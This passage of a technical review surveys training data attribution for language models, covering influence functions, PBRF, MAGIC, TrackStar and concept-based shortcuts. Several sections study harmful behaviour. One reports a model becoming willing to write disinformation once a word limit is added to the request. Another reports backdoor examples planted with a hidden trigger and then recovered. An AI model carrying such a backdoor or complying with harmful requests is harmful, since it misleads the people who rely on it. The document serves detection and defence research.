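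The answer in example A is more flattering, but the model would have flattered the user almost as much anyway, so it can learn more from example B.

Kowal and colleagues timed four of these methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | A query that doesn't depend on exact wording |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Effects in layers above the concept |
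| Projection difference | 142 | Curvature, and how training carries over to other texts |
| Vector filter | 57 | Also what the model already does |

The first two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. The shortcuts can also run on the original model, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it.

The same dot product can be used to search a much larger collection. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains and first-person accounts of abuse. A page about cruelty can activate a concept without encouraging a model to be cruel. The models' real pretraining data is secret, so the pages were a stand-in. Vetter and colleagues call the attribution correlational.

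### Matching two kinds of difference

Persona vectors start from a trait that someone can describe in an instruction, whereas Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a change between two checkpoints of the same model. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time if the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

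The method represents this change and each training example in the same way:

1. For a prompt on which the checkpoints differ, run both answers through the earlier checkpoint and average each answer's activations. Subtract the earlier checkpoint's answer from the later one's.
2. Average these differences over 150 such prompts to get the probe.
3. For each training example, subtract the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one.
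4. Rank the training examples by the cosine between their difference and the probe.

This is close to the projection difference but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own, which makes sense because preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the highest-ranked examples, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked examples showed the reverse. Steering the earlier checkpoint with the probe also made it comply more often, but only when the formatting instruction was present, so the probe had captured something narrower than general harmfulness.

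Ranking all 378,000 training examples took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30, compared with 128 GPU-hours for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. These figures exclude building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint with and without the formatting instruction, about 3.2 million answers in total for a judge to score. The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts, but ranking with the LLM judge didn't require them.

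Ordinary fine-tuning has no rejected answers, so Rosser and Lee adapted the method by measuring how each training document's activations differ between the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning.

### Attributing a component or a policy

Attribution can target individual model components as well as concept directions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the query's loss with a measure of how well an attention head, neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature performs its function. It keeps the Hessian but restricts the calculation to that component's parameters. For induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence, the top-ranked training texts were repetitive code, XML and LaTeX. Removing such texts from the training of small models delayed the heads' formation, whereas removing random texts made almost no difference.

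This works when researchers already know which component to study. Refusing harmful requests may depend on many features at once, so Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first fit a simple model of the behaviour. For thousands of prompts, they record the activations $X$ of 75 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the log-probability $Y$ that its answer begins "I can't". Ridge regression then gives each feature a weight:

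$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

They call these weights a symbolic policy. To score a training example, they take a single gradient step on it, estimate the resulting changes in $X$ and $Y$, and calculate the change in the weights, $\Delta W$. The example's overall score is $\Delta W \cdot W$.

Suppose a single feature has activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts whose refusal log-probabilities are $-10$ and $-20$. With $\lambda = 5$, the weight is $-50/10 = -5$. A training example that raises the second log-probability to $-15$ changes the weight to $-4$, so its score is $1 \times (-5) = -5$. The score is negative because the example opposes the current policy, even though it makes the model more inclined to refuse.

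The individual features are more informative than the overall score. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog shifted the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended. It also shifted a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright permissions towards compliance.

The policy is the weak part of the method. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, when always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Even so, explaining how training changed these weights may reveal little about how it changed the chatbot. Habibi and colleagues studied only refusal, in one small model, and a single gradient step can't capture how examples interact over a training run.

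### Whether attribution needs gradients

The speed of the shortcuts has encouraged the stronger claim that attribution doesn't need parameter gradients at all. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) provided early evidence for this claim by showing that activation similarity matched test examples to training examples of the same class more accurately than influence functions did. But that test rewards resemblance, which is what activation similarity measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a similarity search for attribution and does not claim to estimate the effect of removing an example.

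*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) makes a more serious case because it does aim to predict the effect of retraining. The method takes overlapping subsets of the training data and, for each one, learns a small adjustment that uses the model's activations to shift its predictions as training on that subset might. Applying every adjustment to a query gives one measurement per subset. If only a few training examples matter, these measurements are enough to identify them. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples. The method needs no named concept and no gradient for each training example, although it still uses gradient descent to learn the adjustments.

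*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) takes a middle position, describing each example by its activations and the gradient of the loss with respect to them. This gradient is a much smaller vector than the gradient with respect to all the parameters.

The rankings from activation methods mostly disagree with those from gradient methods, which suggests that activation methods are not simply faster ways to compute the same thing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and found low agreement between families that use different kinds of information. Kowal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions on three of their four datasets, although both use gradients and a Hessian. The choice of target evidently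 matters a great deal, separately from the choice between gradients and activations.

The main objection to the stronger claim is that the projection difference and the vector filter need someone to name the concept first. A developer who has never thought of checking for sycophancy won't build a probe for it. But they can apply an influence function to any puzzling reply, before anyone has decided what is wrong with it.

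Researchers have tried to find the concept automatically in two experiments. Goodfire compared random user prompts with random training examples and grouped them by the similarity of their difference vectors. One group showed that the model had become more willing to carry out harmful requests, and others showed changes in formatting and longer greetings. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this would have uncovered the role of the formatting instruction.

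Kowal and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a very small language model and looked for internal features that appeared only after training on the triggered examples. Using those features as targets for Concept Influence, they recovered the planted examples with an average precision of about 0.95, without specifying the trigger. But they had the model from before the trigger was planted and both clean and triggered data to compare, whereas someone investigating a finished model often has neither the earlier model nor such data.

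## Do the scores predict what retraining would do?

A reply, a kernel and a concept direction can each produce a different ranking of the same training data. One way to judge between the rankings is to change the data, train again and check whether the behaviour changes as the scores predicted. This test matters most for influence functions, because their formula estimates that change. The estimate is usually good for linear models but often poor for neural networks, and researchers disagree about how much the poor estimates matter.

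### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training reaches the loss's only minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there.

Neural networks usually have many equally good minima, and the one that training finds depends on where it starts. For example, a model might have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. One training example moves $a$ to 1 and another moves $b$ to 1, so training ends at $(1, 1)$. If we delete the example for $b$ and train again from the start, nothing moves $b$, so training ends at $(1, 0)$. If we continue training from $(1, 1)$ without that example, nothing changes, because the model already fits the remaining one. The influence function also predicts no change, because the deleted example has a gradient of zero at $(1, 1)$, so its prediction is right for continued training but wrong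 for retraining from scratch.

A neural network's loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Damping makes the formula usable in those cases, but it acts as a penalty on moving the parameters, and real retraining has no such penalty.

Large models also rarely train until the loss stops falling, so further training can lower the loss even when nothing is deleted. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested an image classifier trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They measured the effect of deleting one photograph by training for two more epochs without it. But two more epochs on all the photographs lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily be much larger than the effect of a single deletion. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was below 0.15.

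### Fragile, or accurate about something else

Basu and colleagues also tested much smaller networks, where they could control more conditions. On a tiny dataset of flower measurements, the scores' rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For a single small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

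The pattern had exceptions. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network reached 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different interpretation. They split the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three come from the broken assumptions: starting from the trained parameters instead of from scratch, adding damping, and using a model that hasn't converged. The other two are approximation errors, from treating the change as linear and inverting the Hessian inexactly. The broken assumptions accounted for most of the gap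 in every neural network they tried, and for most networks the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller.

They concluded that damped influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes where the parameters would go if the model unlearned example $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and the parameters themselves, close to what they were. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped and $h_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$. The PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

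$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \epsilon\, L(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon = 1/n$ for a deletion. The last term is the damping. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output $u$ is from the old output $v$ by means of the loss $\ell_i$ on that example:

$$D_i(u, v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla \ell_i(v)^\top (u - v).$$

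For the squared loss $(u - y)^2$, this is $(u - v)^2$. The correct answer $y$ no longer appears, so the model's own predictions replace the training labels, and the unfinished model counts as already optimal.

Suppose we estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 but stop training early, when the estimate is 3. If we delete the number 3 and train to the end, the estimate rises by 1.33, to 4.33. But training to the end without deleting anything would raise it by 1, to 4. The PBRF leaves out this effect of longer training. Here it gives no change, because the estimate already equals the deleted number.

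Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training images of digits, one at a time, and compared the influence function's estimates with three measurements of the change in test loss. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | $-0.55$ | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | $-0.19$ | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | $-0.16$ | 0.51 | 0.99 |
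| VGG13 | 0.45 | $-0.28$ | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, most of the correlations in the two retraining columns could be due to chance. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong for that. In a small language model trained for ten epochs, lack of convergence contributed most to the gap.

The PBRF has since become the usual target for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, introduces it as a response to the poor performance of the original formula. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against this local counterfactual. The PBRF suits someone who wants to find mislabelled examples or understand what a model currently relies on. But a developer who plans to delete data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining, and scores that match the PBRF well may not estimate that effect well.

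### Deleting several examples at once

Even when all three assumptions hold, influence functions underestimate the effect of deleting a group of similar examples. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, whose mean is 5.2. The formula predicts that deleting one of the tens lowers the mean by

$$\frac{1}{5}(10 - 5.2) = 0.96.$$

Influence scores add up, so the predicted fall in the mean from deleting both tens is 1.92. Deleting them leaves 1, 2 and 3, so the mean actually falls from 5.2 to 2, a drop of 3.2. The prediction is too small because each ten partly hides the effect of deleting the other.

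A Newton step corrects this by recalculating the curvature from the remaining examples. Three fifths of the numbers are left, so the curvature is three fifths of what it was, and the prediction becomes $1.92 / 0.6 = 3.2$. The Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group of removed examples, whereas an influence function reuses the same one.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how fast the two errors grow. They studied logistic regression with $d$ parameters and $n$ random training examples, from which they deleted $k$ examples at random, with $n$ much larger than $k^2$ and $d^2$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average error of the Newton step is

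$$\frac{kd}{n^2},$$

and the average distance between the Newton step and the influence function is

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives $\sqrt{k/d} + \sqrt{d/k}$. For a single deletion from a model with 100 parameters, the ratio is about 10, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the old curvature. Earlier theory assumed that the loss curves upwards strongly everywhere, which isn't true for logistic regression. The theory's error bounds were also too loose to explain why the Newton step did better in practice.

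The rescaled influence function is a correction that takes less computation. It calculates a Newton step for each deletion separately and adds the steps up. For the two tens it predicts a fall of 2.4, which is closer but still too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose also multiplying this sum by $n/(n-k)$. With five numbers this gives 4, which is too large, but in a large dataset the two corrections hardly overlap. When they deleted random film reviews from the training data of a sentiment classifier, the multiplied sum was about as accurate as the full Newton step, and both were much more accurate than the two simpler formulas.

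These results cover only convex losses. They are relevant to TRAK, which replaces the network with a logistic regression, but they don't show that this replacement is good. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation got sharply worse as they deleted more examples, even as an estimate of the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore defines a PBRF for a whole group and evaluates linear estimates against it. Summed scores would probably underestimate the effect of removing a thousand near-identical web pages.

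### Chance in training

Random seeds can hide the effect of deleting an example, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". It treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the training set $S$. The task is then to predict how the distribution of the query changes:

$$f(\theta(S)) \quad\longrightarrow\quad f(\theta(S \setminus \{z\})).$$

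One can measure this change by the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The linear datamodeling score depends only on the mean. Suppose every training run produces a model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. With one training example deleted, nine runs in ten produce a model that never gives that answer, and the tenth produces one that always does. The mean is still 10%, but a developer who trains one model faces a very different risk.

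In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this kind of difference between two neighbouring training points. Deleting one shifted the average prediction most, while deleting the other changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

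They also proved that influence functions can be meaningful even when there is more than one minimum. If training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles quickly into a local minimum, the exact effect of slightly changing an example's weight in that run approaches the influence function at that minimum, apart from any movement in flat directions. Adding the predicted change to each of many trained models then gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the exact effect and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. Training of large language models generally stops well before that point.

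### Differentiating the training run

Unrolled differentiation does not rely on the final parameters alone. It follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as we reduce the weight of example $z$. If each step uses all the data, with step size $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, \nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

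The first term is what remains of earlier effects, and the last is the new effect of reducing the example's weight at this step. With a step size of 0.1 and a constant gradient $g$, each step in a direction with a curvature of 2 multiplies $r$ by 0.8 and adds $0.1g$. So $r$ approaches $0.5g$, the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence function. It gets 67% of the way in five steps and 99% in 20.

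In the earlier example of a direction with curvature 0.001, damping reduced the influence function's estimate from $1{,}000g$ to $9.9g$. Tracing the effect through 100 steps of training gives almost the same estimate, $9.95g$. Damping therefore approximates a training run too short for the parameters to move far along flat directions.

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, saves work by replacing the $K$ steps in each of its segments with a single formula. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, it multiplies the gradient by

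$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^K}{\lambda}.$$

This is close to $1/\lambda$ in steep directions, as in an influence function, and close to $\eta K$ in flat ones, as in TracIn. With a few checkpoints and a Hessian approximation for each segment, SOURCE can handle many queries using a few times as much compute as EK-FAC. In the GPT-2 experiment of Quirke and colleagues, it was more accurate than EK-FAC but far less accurate than MAGIC.

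Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the choice of training examples can change the result. They call this single-model attribution because it predicts how one particular model would have turned out. When they deleted a random 1% of a small classifier's training images, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' losses, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes, whereas the other two methods' scores were the wrong order of magnitude.

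The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. MAGIC uses the exact training run that the retraining repeats, while EK-FAC uses only the final weights from that run. To predict what a new seed would produce, one has to average MAGIC's predictions over several training runs.

MAGIC's prediction is also still linear, so for the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 it would give 1.92, like any exact first derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom found that its accuracy fell as they deleted up to 20% of the data. Their deletions were random and usually left most near-copies of any example in place, which makes them an easier test than deleting all the copies of a text.

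Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query on the image classifier, EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But these older methods do most of their computation only once, so they take less computation overall when there are many queries. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard training often doesn't do. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

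### Sharing the work between queries

Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass through training can compute influences for a weighted sum of queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use this to reduce the computation per query in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Suppose three training examples have influences of $(2, 0, 1)$ on one query and $(2, 1, 0)$ on another. A backward pass for the sum of the queries gives $(4, 1, 1)$. A forward pass then measures how strongly each query's influences align with this list, and projecting each query onto it gives $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$ for both. This identifies the example that matters to both queries but loses the differences between them on the other two examples. More passes with different weights recover those differences.

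How to choose the weights depends on the goal. One version, MAGE, minimises the total error in the scores, so queries with large influences dominate. The other, SPELL, gives all queries equal importance and does better on the linear datamodeling score. Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 queries, for an image classifier and for a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. These are SPELL's scores after random deletions of 1% of the data, with costs that assume three to five training runs per backward pass and leave out the forward passes:

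| Backward passes | Training runs per query | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 3 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the passes gives a bit more than a third of MAGIC's score. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL with other ways of choosing the weights, but not with EK-FAC or SOURCE, so it is unclear whether 50 passes are worth the compute.

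Sam Gunn's 2026 method also uses higher derivatives, which could help predict the effects of deleting groups. In the five-number example, the first derivative predicts a fall of 1.92. Adding the second raises the prediction to 2.69, and adding the third raises it to 3.00, closer to the true 3.2. According to Liaw and colleagues, the method can predict the effects of deleting any $k$ chosen groups to within $\varepsilon$, using about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ training runs. Ignoring constants, a thousand groups at an error of 0.1 would take about 700 runs, and a million groups only twice as many. Like the guarantee for prompts, this one holds only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly.

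### Whether a better Hessian helps

The evidence suggests that a more accurate Hessian brings influence functions a little closer to retraining, but less than we would expect if a crude Hessian were the main problem. Basu and colleagues computed the exact Hessian for their flower network, and it improved the correlation with retraining only marginally. *Under the Influence* found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's extra correction over plain K-FAC, although it used compressed gradients and judged the methods by whether they found relevant sentences. However, EK-FAC scored higher than TrackStar in the GPT-2 experiment, and a carefully chosen Hessian improved the scores for diffusion models.

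These findings fit the five-part breakdown by Bae and colleagues. A better Hessian reduces the error in estimating the PBRF, but it can't close the gap between the PBRF and retraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, the much larger jump from EK-FAC to MAGIC came from following the training run.

### Influence at different stages of training

A single score per example also hides how that example's influence changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helped the network with the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, it made the network worse on the sparrow, because the network had to learn how mammals differ from birds.

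They measured this with the Bayesian influence function, which uses the covariance of two examples' losses over a cloud of parameter settings. Suppose that during a transition, a share $p$ of the cloud is still in the old stage and the rest is in the new one. If moving to the new stage changes the average losses on the two examples by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the covariance gains an extra term

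$$p(1 - p)\, \Delta_1 \Delta_2,$$

which is largest when the cloud is evenly split. Peaks in influence can therefore mark the moment when the model learns a distinction, and the examples with the highest peaks are those that the new stage treats most differently.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the sign changes and peaks by retraining the network without one example and comparing the losses throughout training. When they left the example out for only a short period, the loss changed most if that period coincided with the peak. In language models, they found similar sudden changes for tokens such as delimiters and repeated patterns, at times that matched known stages of learning.

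An influence function computed at the end of training can't show when an example mattered. MAGIC accounts for timing in principle, because its score sums the contributions from each training step, but an early benefit and a later harm can cancel in the total. Keeping the contributions separate would show when the example helped or hurt, which could help a developer who can reorder the training data but doesn't want to delete any of it.

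### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers mostly agree that exact derivatives predict the effects of small random deletions well, and that influence functions at the final parameters match the PBRF better than they match retraining. They disagree about what this means for pretraining. Grosse and colleagues treat agreement with the PBRF as sufficient for studying how large models generalise. Ilyas and Engstrom's results suggest that these influence functions may predict a retrained model's behaviour poorly. But MAGIC's best results come from small classifiers and fine-tuned language models, with random deletions and a fixed seed. A developer tracing a harmful behaviour would instead delete a chosen group of texts, including near-copies, and train a new model with a new seed.

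A direct test would pretrain a language model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. For each of 20 behaviours, EK-FAC, SOURCE, MAGIC averaged over several runs, and keyword search would each be used to choose training data to delete, in groups of three different sizes. Retraining with five new seeds for each group would take 1,200 runs, plus some with random deletions for comparison. At six operations per parameter per token, the 1,200 runs need about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 100,000 hours on a processor that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Computing the attributions would add to this, especially for MAGIC.

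If EK-FAC predicted the order and rough size of the changes, its poor record on small deletions would matter little in practice. If only MAGIC did, outsiders would have no reliable way to predict the effects of retraining when developers release only a model's final parameters. Retraining a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data would take a hundredth of the computation. But Grosse and colleagues found that larger models are influenced by more abstractly related texts, so a good result for the small model might not hold for a large one.

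## Do the top-ranked examples carry the property being traced?

An example can affect an output without being about it. Pages that mention Warsaw only in passing could make a model more likely to name it as the capital of Poland, and a retraining test would correctly identify them as influential. But someone who asks where the model learned this fact usually wants a text that states it.

### Fact tracing and keyword search

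Fact tracing is the search for the training texts from which a model learned a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the task and a benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned mT5, a language model, on Wikipedia sentences whose facts were already labelled. They tested only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so it had probably learned them from the sentences that stated them.

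Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, an average over all facts. A fact scores 1 if the highest-ranked text that states it is first in the ranking, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. BM25, which matches keywords and doesn't use the model, scored 0.78. Similarity of internal activations scored 0.64, and TracIn scored 0.49.

The benchmark may have favoured BM25, because the questions and the sentences shared many words. The gradient method was also at a disadvantage because mT5 was pretrained on Wikipedia. The model may have already partly learned many of the facts, in which case the fine-tuning gradients would reveal little about them.

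To remove both problems, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities with several spellings each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and related them to each other at random. On these facts, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten examples were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. However, TracIn only had to rank the true sources against about 300 other examples, which made the task much easier. When Chang and colleagues tried TRAK on real facts, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 with a similarly small set of candidates, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

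Their own method, TrackStar, did far better on large collections. These are the results for about 5,400 facts, with every method searching the model's whole pretraining data:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the probability of the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.64 | 83% | 0.54 |
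| TrackStar | 0.34 | 52% | 2.11 |

The last column gives the average result of the earlier training-step test on the top ten passages.

BM25 did better on factual support and TrackStar on influence, so Chang and colleagues concluded that support and influence differ. Their best evidence is a second test, on Wikipedia sentences with labelled facts. A training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, while a step on a sentence TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90. So even a perfect search for supporting sentences would have missed many of the most influential ones. The test somewhat favours gradient methods, because they estimate something close to the effect of one small training step.

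In one test, BM25 found more influential examples than TrackStar, a gradient method. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced whole sentences it had generated. One training step on BM25's top result changed the likelihood of the sentence by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's and 1.6% for a random text. They ran TrackStar without its adjustment for what the queries have in common, used only 25 queries, and counted both increases and decreases in likelihood. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of gradient methods depends on the model and the query. Berdoz and colleagues also argue that factual support is the wrong standard for open-ended writing, because a generated sentence may combine facts and style from many texts and have no single correct source.

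### What TrackStar found instead

For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the entities. (A language model judged which passages stated a fact, with error rates of 11% to 13% in a manual check.)

Many of the other results plausibly helped the model guess. When Chang and colleagues asked for the native language of the writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam but not that he spoke Dutch. Other passages shared only a first name with the person in question, which can hint at nationality. Some results were noise, such as the announcement for a comedy podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

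Passages that state the fact ranked higher as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. This suggests that better models rely more on explicit statements, though it could also mean that the method works better on better models.

### Training with and without the property

*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, tests more carefully whether top-ranked examples have the property being traced. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and used a filter to find every training sentence that had it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the full model had presumably learned those answers from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the full model's ten top-ranked examples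 were among the removed sentences.

They did this for four grammatical phenomena, using GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test question was a minimal pair, made up of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. With the largest corpus, filtering lowered accuracy on reflexives such as "himself" from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on sentences with "there are" fell only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

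These are the shares of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
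| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | Level with K-FAC |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

BM25's perfect score for reflexives largely reflects how the test was set up. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, and the filter counted any sentence containing a reflexive as having the property, so a keyword search for the differing word was almost certain to find sentences that counted.

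The other figures also depend on the filters. In a manual check, the filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" had 62% precision and 62% recall, so K-FAC's results may include some hits counted as misses and some misses counted as hits. Most hits also shared the query's key word, from 79% for words like "anymore" to 99% for the questions, so the methods may have been tracing particular words more than the construction.

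For facts, the researchers used pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a sentence as a hit if it mentioned both. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Both results are far better than chance, because each fact's few relevant sentences were mixed with five million others. But a sentence can mention Warsaw and Poland without saying that Warsaw is the capital, so the share that stated the fact was probably lower.

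With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany. For grammar, most misses were related to the construction. For example, a sentence might contain a negation but no word like "anymore", or describe a boy hurting his knee instead of himself.

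### Ranking by contrast

The figures for grammar and facts come from a ranking that most users could not produce. It scores each training example $z$ by its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ minus its influence on the incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-).$$

Suppose the query is "The boy hurt himself". A training sentence about a boy who hurt his knee has an influence of 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.29 on the version with "herself". Another, about a king who crowned himself, has influences of 0.12 and 0.02. The knee sentence ranks first by influence on the correct sentence alone, but the king sentence ranks first by the difference between the two influences (0.10 against 0.01). The subtraction removes the effect of whatever the two versions share, much as contrastive explanations do for the words of a prompt.

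This requires an incorrect version that differs only in the property of interest, and someone who knows which version is correct. A paragraph of medical advice from a chatbot has no such counterpart, because one could change it in countless ways. A developer who already suspects a particular claim could replace just that claim, but this doesn't help a developer who is still working out what went wrong.

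Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, the "there are" sentences and the questions, but retrieved far fewer relevant sentences for reflexives and words like "anymore". On facts, BM25 did substantially better with the correct sentence alone than when it was contrasted with an incorrect one. Subtracting the keywords of "Paris is in Germany" from those of "Paris is in France" leaves only the two countries, so any sentence about France ranks as highly as one about Paris and France.

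### Indirect evidence for grammar

One can remove highly ranked sentences that lack the property, retrain the model, and see whether it still learns the construction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using language models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and set aside all direct evidence, meaning sentences that matched a hand-written description of the construction. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

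Removing the sentences that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five starting points. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. In most cases, removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest had little effect. For example, the models' accuracy on sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" was 82% originally, 82% after removing BM25's choices and 42% after removing EK-FAC's.

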